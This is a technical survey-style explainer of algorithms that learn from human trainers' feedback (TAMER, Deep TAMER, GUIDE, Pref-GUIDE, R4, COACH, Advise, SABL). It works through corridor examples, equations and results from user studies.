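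For fast tasks in general, Knox and colleagues proposed a gamma density, a curve that rises quickly and then tails off slowly. They chose its shape to match reaction times that the psychologist William Hockley had measured in people searching for items on a screen. They also suggested timing each trainer on a similar search task and adjusting the density to fit.

TAMER assigns feedback only to past actions. Knox and colleagues give the example of an owner who shouts "No!" when her dog stares at a cupcake. She doesn't mind the staring, but she expects the dog to eat the cupcake next. TAMER would treat the shout as punishment for staring, just as the kitchen robot's algorithm treated hints about the next move as feedback on the previous one.

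### What makes the myopic choice optimal

A TAMER agent uses its predictions the way a Q-learning agent uses action values. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, accordingly interprets a TAMER trainer's signal as roughly the action value under the policy she wants:

H(s, a) ≈ Q^π(s, a), where π is the policy the trainer has in mind

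Knox and Stone justify this by the foresight of an attentive trainer, whose signal already covers an action's consequences.

The numbers don't have to equal action values, because the agent only compares them within a state. Knox and Stone state the condition for Ĥ to produce the same policy as H. For any two actions in the same state,

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

This is more than a greedy agent needs, since the order of the inferior actions doesn't affect its choices. Its policy is optimal for the task if, in every state the agent can reach, the trainer's reward is highest for an optimal action and the model also ranks that action highest.

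The corridor trainer's rewards work for a TAMER agent because she ranks moving right first in every cell. The constant that makes looping attractive to a far-sighted agent has no effect here, since it raises both predictions equally. She could even be generous in cell 2, with +3 and +2, and strict in cell 3, with −1 and −2. But the people in the dog experiment who praised every step onto a path tile would fail to train a TAMER agent, because their praise gives it no reason to prefer going forward to going back.

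Even with a good trainer, the agent can learn the wrong policy if its reward model can't represent her judgments. Suppose a corridor has five cells with the goal in the middle, so the agent should move right from the cells on the left and left from the cells on the right. A model with only one weight for each direction predicts the same rewards in every cell, so its greedy choice is wrong on one side however well she trains it. More flexible models can represent the right policy, but they may still generalise wrongly to states where the trainer has given no feedback.

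The model's inputs also affect how much the trainer has to get right. Knox and colleagues tried a model that predicted reward from the state alone and saw no appreciable learning. To teach such a model, a trainer would have to rank all the states correctly, whereas with a model of states and actions she only has to favour the best action in each state.

Training can also stop early because only the ranking of the predictions matters. With a small step size and few signals, the predictions may never get close to the trainer's actual rewards, but the agent can already be choosing well. A satisfied trainer can then leave, since the agent doesn't update its predictions when there is no signal.

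The agent usually doesn't need random actions to explore. If it does something wrong, the trainer punishes it until that action's predicted reward falls below another's, and the agent then tries the other action. Knox and Stone warn that this fails when there are good actions the trainer doesn't know about. Premature praise could cause a similar problem, because an agent that predicts a high reward for a mediocre action will keep choosing it instead of trying others.

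TAMER assumes there is a ranking to learn. Its updates let recent signals gradually outweigh old ones, so the model can follow a trainer whose standards rise slowly. But if her feedback depends on the agent's current policy, there is no fixed ranking. The COACH algorithm, discussed in the next section, starts from this objection.

### Fast learning and a lower ceiling

In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, nine people each practised on two agents before training a third, whose results counted. By their third game, these third agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned from the game's own reward.

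| Method | Mean lines at game 3 | Mean lines at peak | Games needed for peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method (CE+RL) | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents, but it needed 1,000 times as many games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. The trainers' patience and knowledge of Tetris, as well as the linear model, may therefore have limited the TAMER agents' performance.

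The comparison slightly favors TAMER, because its count of three games leaves out the trainers' two practice runs. The other programs also used different features and learning schedules, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of human reward. Still, the gap in early learning is too large for these differences to matter much, since three of the four other methods had learned nothing after 100 games.

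The comparison was closer in Mountain Car, where Knox and Stone gave the same kind of linear model to Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns action values from the task reward. They tuned one Sarsa agent for total reward over the first 3 episodes and another for total reward over the first 20. Each of the nineteen trainers trained three agents for 20 episodes each, and the first agent was for practice.

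Throughout the run, the TAMER agents did better on average than the agent tuned for 3 episodes. They also did better than the agent tuned for 20 episodes during the first five episodes, and about as well after that. The TAMER agents had the highest total reward over the whole run.

Results varied widely around the average from trainer to trainer. Agents taught by the five most successful trainers consistently beat both Sarsa agents, while those taught by the five least successful did somewhat worse than the Sarsa agent tuned for 20 episodes. Sorting trainers by their results exaggerates this gap, because some of them were lucky or unlucky. Technical knowledge doesn't seem to explain the differences, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

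This trade-off between early speed and final performance led Knox and Stone to combine human reward with the task reward in TAMER+RL, which a later section covers.

### Deep TAMER and learning from images

A designer had to choose the features for these linear models by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network that learns from screen pixels. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which a player positions a character, releases the ball and can then make it swerve once. The agent chose one of four actions about 20 times a second.

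The state consisted of the two latest game images, or 51,200 numbers. A person can't give enough feedback to train a large network on such inputs from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues trained part of it beforehand. They collected images while an agent acted at random, and trained an autoencoder on them. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. One compresses an image into a short code, and the other tries to reconstruct the image from it. They kept the compressing network, which reduced each state to 100 numbers, and froze it. Only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units, had to learn from the trainer.

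Deep TAMER also handles delay differently. For an action that lasted from time tˢ to tᵉ and a signal h at time tᶠ, the loss is

loss = w(tˢ, tᵉ, tᶠ) × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

The weight w is the probability that the signal was meant for that action, calculated from a delay density as in TAMER. TAMER compares the signal with one credit-weighted prediction for the whole group of recent actions. Deep TAMER instead moves each action's prediction towards the signal separately, and w determines how strongly.

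The difference shows up if the trainer repeatedly gives the +1 from the Mountain Car example with the same credits. Under TAMER's rule, the weights settle at 1.2 for right and 0.4 for left, whose weighted average is 1. Under Deep TAMER's loss, both predictions eventually reach 1, so the agent no longer has a preference and needs other signals to tell the actions apart. If the trainer also gives −1 with credits of 0.75 for left and 0.25 for right, the predictions under Deep TAMER's loss settle at +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left.

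Deep TAMER stores each signal in a feedback replay buffer, together with every action that might have caused it, so that the network can learn from it more than once. The network trains on each new signal immediately and on a random sample from the buffer every ten steps. Trainers gave a signal about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network made about 4 updates from new signals and 10 from stored ones.

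Nine people trained Bowling agents for 15 minutes each, after a 10-minute practice session. Their agents overtook the trainers' own average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers. The trainers' scores were easy to beat, because each trainer had played only two games, partly to learn the rules. The professional's score is a more demanding comparison. Both comparisons support the idea that people can judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves.

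At the time, deep reinforcement learning programs scored between 35 and 70 points out of 270 in Bowling after days of training. Another nine people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Warnell and colleagues attribute this to the linear model. But Deep TAMER also had a pretrained encoder, a different loss and a replay buffer, and they didn't test these changes separately.

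They did test one choice, the delay density. They assumed that any delay from about 0.2 to 4 seconds was equally likely, which spreads each signal over about 76 actions. For comparison, eight trainers taught agents that used Knox and colleagues' gamma density, and these agents learned less well. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw. The gamma density gives less than 2 per cent of the credit to actions that old, whereas the uniform density gives them just over half.

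These trainers reacted to outcomes more than they predicted them, although Knox and Stone's argument relies on trainers' foresight. Reacting worked in Bowling because the result of a throw appears within seconds. In a task where a mistake takes a minute to show, a trainer who waited for the result would punish the wrong actions.

Warnell and colleagues studied only this game. Other researchers later applied neural networks to COACH, added human signals to a task reward in methods such as DQN-TAMER, and tried to read approval from facial expressions and brain waves. Deep TAMER became a baseline for newer methods.

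### Continuous ratings from fifty people

One of these methods, GUIDE, replaces key presses with a continuous rating. The trainer moves the mouse up and down over a window while watching, and the mouse's position gives a number between −1 and 1 at every step. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested GUIDE with 50 people who had no training in the tasks. Most studies in the field had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers.

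With a continuous rating, the agent doesn't have to infer which action caused a key press. GUIDE assumes a fixed delay between what the agent does and the person's rating of it, and shifts all the ratings back by that amount, 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in the other two tasks. The researchers chose these values by trying the tasks themselves.

GUIDE adds the rating to the task reward at each step and maximises the return with γ = 0.99. It is therefore not myopic, and adding the ratings may change which policies are optimal. In two of its tasks, finding a treasure in a maze and catching an opponent at hide-and-seek, the agent also loses 1 point per step. If the ratings are added on their original scale, even the highest rating at every step only cancels this penalty, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. The penalty of 1 per move protected the corridor agent in the same way.

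While the trainer watches, a neural network learns to predict her ratings from states and actions. She leaves after ten minutes, and the network supplies the ratings for further training. The network resembles TAMER's reward model, but here the agent treats the predicted ratings as rewards to add up over time.

In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the other two tasks, agents trained by the 15 people who scored best on a set of cognitive tests had success rates up to 30 per cent higher than agents without a trainer. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat a continuous-action version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

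GUIDE's comparison with agents that had no trainer is better evidence that the ratings helped than its comparison with Deep TAMER. GUIDE's agents received the task reward as well as the ratings, whereas Deep TAMER's learned only from the trainer. Deep TAMER also gave credit only to actions between 0.2 and 1 second old in these two tasks, although the researchers had found that a delay of 1 second matched their own ratings best. It may therefore have missed many of the actions that trainers meant to judge.

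### Turning ratings into comparisons

A network that predicts ratings treats a 0.4 in the first minute as equal to a 0.4 in the tenth. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined the ratings from the GUIDE experiment and found pairs of moments that looked nearly identical but had received very different ratings. They suspect that trainers first reward an agent for trying and later expect results. Inattention could also make ratings inconsistent, so the data don't establish the cause.

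Suppose a trainer in the treasure task first rates wandering at 0.8 and standing still at 0.4. Later, when her standards are higher, she rates heading for the treasure at 0.4 and wandering at 0. A model fitted to the average rating predicts 0.4 for all three, so it doesn't rank one above another. A model that compares only ratings given at about the same time learns that wandering is better than standing still and that heading for the treasure is better than wandering.

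Pref-GUIDE makes such comparisons automatically, so the trainer rates the agent exactly as before. It takes ten consecutive ratings, covering 5 seconds, and compares the short clips of behaviour they belong to, which gives 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating counts as preferred, unless the two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, in which case the pair counts as a tie. The reward model r then learns to predict the preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard model of choices between two options:

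P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

Ji and Chen reused the agents and ratings saved at the end of GUIDE's live phase and changed only the reward model for the training that followed. With the 15 trainers who scored best on cognitive tests, comparisons led to better agents than predicted ratings did in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, comparisons led to slightly worse agents in the treasure task. Comparing nearby ratings removes slow drift, but it can't correct for careless rating from one second to the next.

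A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, reduces this noise by pooling people's judgments. Each trainer's reward model votes on which clip in a pair is better, and a new model learns from the share of votes. This version did best with both groups of trainers, and it beat an expert-written reward function in the treasure and hide-and-seek tasks. But it needs ratings from many people who want the same thing, so it doesn't suit one person training a household robot to her own taste.

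Comparisons also discard information that a far-sighted agent may need. Adding 1 to every predicted reward leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so the data can't determine that constant. In the corridor, a constant of 1 determined whether the agent walked to the goal or looped forever.

### Learning from the order of ratings

Ratings of longer recordings can constrain such sums. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, in which a person watches a recording of the agent and puts it into a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". This is not interactive shaping in the strict sense, because the person judges finished recordings and their reaction time doesn't matter.

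R4 uses only the order of the classes. At each training step, it draws one recording from each class, adds up the discounted rewards that its model predicts for each recording, and ranks the recordings by these returns. The loss is the average squared difference between a recording's predicted rank R̂ and its class c, with both counted from 0:

loss = (1/n) Σ (R̂ᵢ − cᵢ)²

Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, which gives a learning algorithm no indication of how to improve. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the predicted returns.

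Suppose that in the corridor the model has learned the trainer's +1 and −0.5, and γ is close to 1. A recording of the direct route has a return of about 3, while one in which the agent walks to cell 3 and then goes back and forth four times has a return of nearly 4. If a person rates the direct route "good" and the other "bad", the model ranks them in the wrong order. The loss is then 1, and training must change the model's rewards until looping has the lower return, a constraint on the sum of rewards that ratings of single moves don't impose.

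Kharyal and colleagues prove that the reward functions with the lowest loss are exactly those that rank the rated recordings in the same order as the person. The proof assumes that the person rates without error according to a fixed reward function, and that the model can represent that function. It also allows for small errors in the soft ranks. Real trainers' standards shift, which violates the first assumption. Even when both assumptions hold, the result covers only the rated recordings. Two reward functions can agree on all of them and still have different optimal policies, for example if one gives a net positive reward for going around a loop that no recording shows.

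In a study with eight participants, seven rated recordings of Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target, and six rated recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Each person gave 100 ratings per task. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes, a number they could choose themselves, and some put only one recording in a class. They often gave different ratings to recordings with similar scores under the task's own reward.

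Agents trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher scores in both tasks than agents trained with an earlier rating method, which requires fixed boundaries between the classes. The R4 agents did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated, error-free ratings. So R4 worked fairly well despite these eight people's inconsistencies, although its proof doesn't cover them. The study didn't compare R4 with TAMER or GUIDE, and the participants rated a fixed set of recordings, so their standards couldn't shift in response to an improving agent.

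## Using feedback as information about the policy

An agent can also use a trainer's signals to change its policy directly, without a model that predicts her next reward. COACH uses each signal to raise or lower the probability of recent actions. Advise and SABL treat each signal as evidence of which action the trainer considers correct. Each algorithm's guarantee about the final policy depends on the trainer giving feedback in a particular way.

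### COACH puts the trainer in the critic's place

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for policy-dependent feedback, which they had observed in their virtual dog experiment. COACH assumes that each signal is the advantage of the action under the agent's current policy.

The algorithm is a policy gradient method. In these methods, the policy is a formula with adjustable parameters θ that gives each action a probability π(s, a). The agent changes θ in small steps that raise ρ, its expected return from the start. A theorem by Sutton and colleagues (1999) gives the direction in which ρ rises fastest:

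∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q^π(s, a)

The symbol ∇ stands for the rate at which a quantity changes with each parameter. The weight d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted.

The agent doesn't need to calculate the whole sum. It visits states in proportion to d(s) and takes actions in proportion to π(s, a), so it can update after each action. It divides each update by the action's probability, because otherwise frequent actions would count too much. On average, these updates follow ∇ρ:

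change in θ = α × Q^π(s, a) × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state doesn't affect the average update. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. Subtracting V^π(s) turns the action value into the advantage. An ordinary actor-critic algorithm estimates the advantage with a second component, the critic, which learns from rewards. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's signal f instead:

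change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

In the corridor, suppose the agent in cell 2 starts with a preference of 0 for both right and left. It chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that action's preference, so each starts with probability 0.5. A signal f changes the chosen action's preference by α × f × (1 − π(s, a)) and the other action's preference by the same amount in the opposite direction. With α = 0.05, a signal of +1 for moving right raises the preference for right by 0.025 and lowers the preference for left by 0.025, so the probability of moving right rises to about 0.512.

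Once the agent moves right nine times out of ten, the same +1 changes each preference by only 0.005, while a −0.5 for a move to the left changes each by 0.0225. Continuing to praise what the agent already does therefore has little further effect. Giving no feedback (f = 0) leaves θ unchanged.

### A local optimum, if the signals are advantages

MacGlashan and colleagues state that COACH converges to a local optimum of the expected return if the trainer's signals equal the advantages, or equal the action values plus an amount that depends only on the state. At a local optimum, no small change in the policy's parameters raises the return, though a very different policy might.

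The advantages must be those of the agent's current policy, which changes with every signal. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to give them exactly. She can only estimate the policy from the agent's behaviour. Real trainers' signals also don't match the advantage very well, as the dog experiment showed.

The condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary. If the trainer's signals for each move never change, the update above shifts the policy towards the action with the highest average signal in each state. The corridor trainer's constant of 1 cancels out, so the agent learns to move right. But state training, which praises every step onto the path equally, fails here as it does with TAMER.

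### Delay and traces

Real-time COACH adapts the update to fast-moving agents. Several key presses in quick succession add up to one larger signal. To allow for reaction time, the agent credits a signal to the action it took d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running record e of its recent decisions, in which older decisions fade by a factor λ at every step:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a), for the state and action d steps ago
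θ ← θ + αfe

A signal therefore also affects earlier decisions, with its effect multiplied by λ for each step further back. The agent can keep several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses which trace a signal applies to.

Traces partly undo the protection against positive circuits. Each decision eventually receives credit for the signal that follows it, plus λ times the next signal, plus λ² times the one after. That sum is the return with λ as the discount factor. If the signals are exact advantages, the later ones average zero under the agent's own policy, so adding them does no systematic harm. The corridor trainer's signals don't average zero, and if the designer clears the traces at the end of each episode, a COACH agent with λ above about 0.82 can gain by turning back in cell 3, as a reward-maximising agent can when γ is that high.

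COACH's guarantee is therefore most likely to fail when the trainer keeps praising an agent that has stopped improving and the traces are long. Such praise does little harm when the traces are short.

### COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on simulated feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER on an eight-by-five grid. The agent starts in one corner and must reach the next corner along the same edge by going around the six forbidden cells in between. A program supplied three kinds of feedback. The first was a task reward of +5 for the goal and −1 for each forbidden cell. The second added +1 for every action that matched an optimal policy. The third was the exact advantage under the learner's current policy. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

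| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | learned well | could fail to learn | performed poorly |
| Reward for correct actions | failed, because of positive circuits | slightly better than COACH | learned well |
| Advantage | 14 per cent of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | 29 per cent of runs never improved in 100 episodes | learned best |

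Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback it was designed for, so the table mainly shows what happens when it gets another kind. COACH with λ = 0.9 learned reasonable behaviour from the task reward, though more slowly than Q-learning. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how it did on the feedback that trapped Q-learning in circuits.

The comparison may also be unfair to TAMER because it uses a simplified version. As the article states the rule, this version adds a fifth of each signal to its stored estimate, even when the two already match. The original moves the estimate towards the signal and stops when they match.

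### A robot that forgot what it had learned

The only live test of COACH in the article used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, it chose whether to drive forward, drive backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer used a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. A +1 or −1 used a trace with λ = 0.95, which halves a decision's credit in just under half a second. A +4 used λ = 0.9999, so a decision made two minutes earlier kept about 70 per cent of its credit.

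COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. Three were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was near. For the fourth, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and the trainer taught it to approach and leave each object separately. The fifth was to drive to the cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4 to reinforce the whole sequence.

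TAMER, with the same image features, learned only the three simple behaviours. It couldn't learn from the lure because it credits a signal only to actions in the last fraction of a second. It also tended to forget old behaviours when it learned new ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a scenario that reproduces the forgetting. The trainer taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. She then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after she rewarded it once, it drove forward. Suppose the burst of rewards had added up to 5. In TAMER, a single +1 lowers the predicted reward for staying because it is less than 5, and the prediction can drop below the one for driving forward. In COACH, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely.

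This is a convincing demonstration of a specific fault in TAMER, and trainers who reduce their praise as the agent improves could trigger it by accident. The study is weak as a general comparison because the only trainer was a co-author who knew how COACH worked and deliberately used the feedback strategies it was designed for. The robot used a variant of the update that adjusts action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy, so the convergence argument above doesn't strictly apply.

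Deep COACH, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), replaces the hand-built image features with a neural network. As in Deep TAMER, an image encoder learns in advance, without a trainer, and then stays fixed. The encoder reduces each input to 100 numbers, and the trainer's signals adjust only two small layers of at most 30 units each, which keeps the agent responsive to feedback.

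### Advise: the probability that an action is right

COACH makes a small change after each signal. The Advise algorithm, by Griffith and colleagues, instead counts signals and calculates how likely each action is to be optimal. They call the general approach policy shaping. (Animal trainers' practice of rewarding an imperfect action at first and punishing it later has the same name but is unrelated.)

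Each signal is a label, "right" or "wrong". Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right answer, but that each label agrees with it only with probability C, the trainer's consistency. Suppose an action has received p labels of "right" and n of "wrong". If the action is optimal, the probability of these labels is proportional to Cᵖ(1 − C)ⁿ. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ᵖCⁿ. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

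P(optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = p − n

For a trainer with C = 0.8 and three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.008), or about 0.985. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so ten "right" and seven "wrong" give the same result as three "right" and none "wrong". For a trainer with C = 0.55, whose labels are little better than chance, the result is only about 0.65.

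Griffith and colleagues also assume that each state has just one optimal action, so praise for one action is evidence against the others. The weight of an action in the feedback policy π_F is then

C^Δ × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

and the agent divides the weights by their total to turn them into probabilities.

Advise doesn't work alone. The agent also learns from a task reward by Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. To find its own policy π_R, the agent draws random values from these distributions many times and counts how often each action comes out best. It then multiplies the two policies:

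π(s, a) ∝ π_R(s, a) × π_F(s, a)

In cell 2 of the corridor, suppose the trainer's labels give a probability of 0.985 for right and 0.015 for left, while the agent's limited experience gives 0.3 for right and 0.7 for left. Multiplying the two estimates for each action gives about 0.295 for right and 0.011 for left, so the agent moves right with probability 0.96. If much more experience had lowered its own estimate for right to 0.001, it would move right with probability 0.06. In a state where the trainer has given no labels, π_F is the same for all actions and the agent follows its own policy.

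Multiplication is the correct way to combine two independent sources of evidence if the uncertainty of each is estimated accurately. In Bayesian Q-learning, the uncertainty estimates tend to shrink too soon, so Griffith and colleagues added an exploration setting and tuned it by hand.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with simulated trainers

In these experiments, a simulated trainer rather than a person gave the feedback. It compared each action with a list of optimal ones, responded with a chosen probability L, and gave the correct label with probability C. The games were small versions of Pac-Man, on a five-by-five grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger, on a four-by-four grid with two cars.

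Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three methods that first convert the labels into rewards. One adds these rewards to the task reward, and the other two use them to influence the agent's choice of action. The table shows the gain in total reward over an agent without a trainer, measured across 300 episodes and given as a share of the maximum possible reward. "Best other" is the highest gain among the three methods.

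| Simulated trainer | Pac-Man: Advise | Pac-Man: best other | Frogger: Advise | Frogger: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action, always correctly | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Labels every action, 55 per cent correctly | −0.01 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Labels a tenth of actions, always correctly | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Labels half of actions, 80 per cent correctly | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

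(The original table prints L and C the wrong way round for the two middle conditions, as the accompanying discussion of the results makes clear.)

Advise came first in six of the eight comparisons. More importantly, poor labels hardly hurt it. With labels that were 55 per cent correct, one of the other methods scored −2.87 in Pac-Man, while Advise did about as well as an agent without a trainer. The method that added labels to the task reward could also get stuck in loops when labels were rare or inconsistent, with Pac-Man going back and forth between two neighbouring cells until the approaching ghost drove him away.

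Advise had an advantage in these tests because it received the true value of C, while Griffith and colleagues tuned the other methods for perfect labels and kept those settings in the other conditions. They argue that knowing C would not have helped the other methods much, because the settings depend mostly on the size of the task. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, the other methods had almost no effect with the same settings, while Advise still helped.

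When the true consistency, C, was 0.8 and Advise used an estimate of 0.55, the labels made almost no difference. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare.

A later version, Deep Policy Shaping, uses a neural network to generalise from labelled states to similar ones. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, report that on average it matched or beat the methods they compared it with, but they too tested it only in simulation.

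### When labels are wrong for a reason

Advise is guaranteed to find the action most likely to be best given the labels so far. As labels accumulate, this becomes the optimal action with probability 1, as long as C isn't exactly 0.5. The guarantee requires the trainer's errors to be random, so that they cancel out.

A trainer who judges improvement makes errors that don't cancel out. Suppose she labels a detour "right" five times because the agent used to do something worse. With C = 0.8, the agent is then 99.9 per cent sure that the detour is optimal. Once she expects the shortest route, she has to label the detour "wrong" five times just to bring that probability back to one half. State training also can't guarantee an optimal policy, because two moves with equal praise have equal weights, however many labels the trainer gives.

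The simulated trainers could not make either mistake. Griffith and colleagues also changed the games to fit the model by subtracting 10 from the task reward of all but one of the optimal actions in any state that had several. Advise also assumes that each label refers to the action the agent has just taken, and it learns nothing from silence. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) cites 2015 work by Cederborg and colleagues on how to interpret silence in policy shaping.

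### SABL and the meaning of silence

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, include silence in the calculation. Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), models a trainer with three numbers. The error rate ε is the probability that she misjudges an action. If she considers an action correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If she considers it wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it.

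| Trainer's response | Probability if the action is correct | Probability if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

The agent starts by giving every action in a state the same probability of being correct. After each response, it multiplies each probability by the matching entry in the table, rescales the results to add up to 1, and takes the most probable action next time. Praise and punishment have the same effect as labels in Advise with C = 1 − ε, whatever the trainer's habits.

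The meaning of silence depends on the trainer. Suppose ε = 0.05 and the agent has moved right in cell 2, where it has two possible moves and no earlier feedback. If the trainer mostly gives praise (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), her silence lowers the probability that right is correct from 0.5 to 0.14. If she mostly punishes (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), her silence raises the probability to 0.86. If she is equally likely to be silent after correct and incorrect moves, the probability stays at 0.5.

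SABL needs μ₊ and μ₋ in advance, and guessing them the wrong way round makes the agent learn the opposite of what the trainer means. A second version, I-SABL, infers them. Once praise and punishment have shown which action is correct in some states, the agent can check how often the trainer was silent there after right and wrong actions. I-SABL does this with expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating the hidden quantities (here μ₊ and μ₋) and choosing the policy that best fits them. In each state it picks the action with the highest score:

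score = k₁ × (praises − punishments) + k₂ × silences

The weight k₁ is positive when ε is below one half. The weight k₂ is positive if this trainer's silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval.

### How people used praise, punishment and silence

In Loftin and colleagues' user studies, a virtual dog stood in the middle of the screen, and every two seconds a rat approached from one of twelve points around the edge. People had to teach the dog to run towards the rat. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so its decisions had no long-term consequences.

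The researchers classified each training session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions, and whether they responded to more than half of the wrong ones. In the two studies with volunteers, trainers mostly gave praise and left mistakes unpunished in 125 of 227 sessions, and responded to both in 93. They mostly punished in 6 sessions and rarely responded in the other 3. Some of these volunteers came from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is standard advice. In three further studies with paid online workers, trainers combined praise and punishment in 446 of 519 sessions and relied mainly on praise in 59. Whether the agent looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow made no reliable difference.

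The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that averaged rewards of +1 and −1 for each action. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as zero, as Cobot did. SABL learned the whole task in 53 per cent of its sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for the other two, and needed fewer steps.

Silence can't explain this result, because the researchers had set μ₊ equal to μ₋, which makes SABL ignore silence. A more likely reason is how the algorithms weigh evidence. An action praised once averages 1, while an action praised nine times and punished once averages 0.8. An averaging agent therefore chooses the first, whereas SABL chooses the second because a net total of eight praises is much stronger evidence than one. SABL also used only the last signal after each action, so trainers could correct a mistaken signal immediately, while the other two algorithms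 added up all the signals.

The second volunteer study tested whether inferring the meaning of silence helps. I-SABL and SABL took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the task right, but I-SABL needed significantly fewer steps to learn all of it. This is consistent with how I-SABL works, since it has to learn some correct actions before it can infer the trainer's habits. The evidence comes from only 26 people who finished at least one session, and most volunteers in this study gave mainly praise. Inferring the meaning of silence would help less with the online workers, who were rarely silent.

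SABL is guaranteed to find the policy under which the trainer's record of praise, punishment and silence is most probable, even if the trainer makes random errors. I-SABL has the same aim but treats the trainer's habits as unknown. It uses expectation maximisation, which can settle on a policy that is only locally the best fit. Random errors were infrequent in this easy task. The researchers estimated that 8.5 per cent of the volunteers' explicit signals were wrong, and 3.4 per cent of those from one group of online workers.

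The model fails when a trainer changes her habits. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept the same strategy from the first half of a session to the second in 84.7 per cent of cases, so about one session in seven departed from the model. The most harmful change would be if a trainer who mostly gives praise began to stay silent when satisfied. In cell 2, with ε, μ₊ and μ₋ as above, five silences after moving right outweigh three earlier praises, and the agent turns left.

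### When a learned advantage is mistaken for a reward

COACH, Advise and SABL deliberately avoid treating feedback as reward. But a designer can learn something close to an advantage and unknowingly use it as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines how this happens when people compare short clips of behaviour.

The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose each move in the corridor has a reward of −1. A clip in which the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3 has the same total, −2, as one in which it walks from cell 3 to cell 1, so people should have no preference under this assumption. But most would prefer the first clip, because the agent makes no mistakes in it, while in the second it falls short of the best possible return by 2 on each move. If people judge clips by this shortfall, called regret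 in the literature, the function that best predicts their choices is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for moving right and −2 for moving left.

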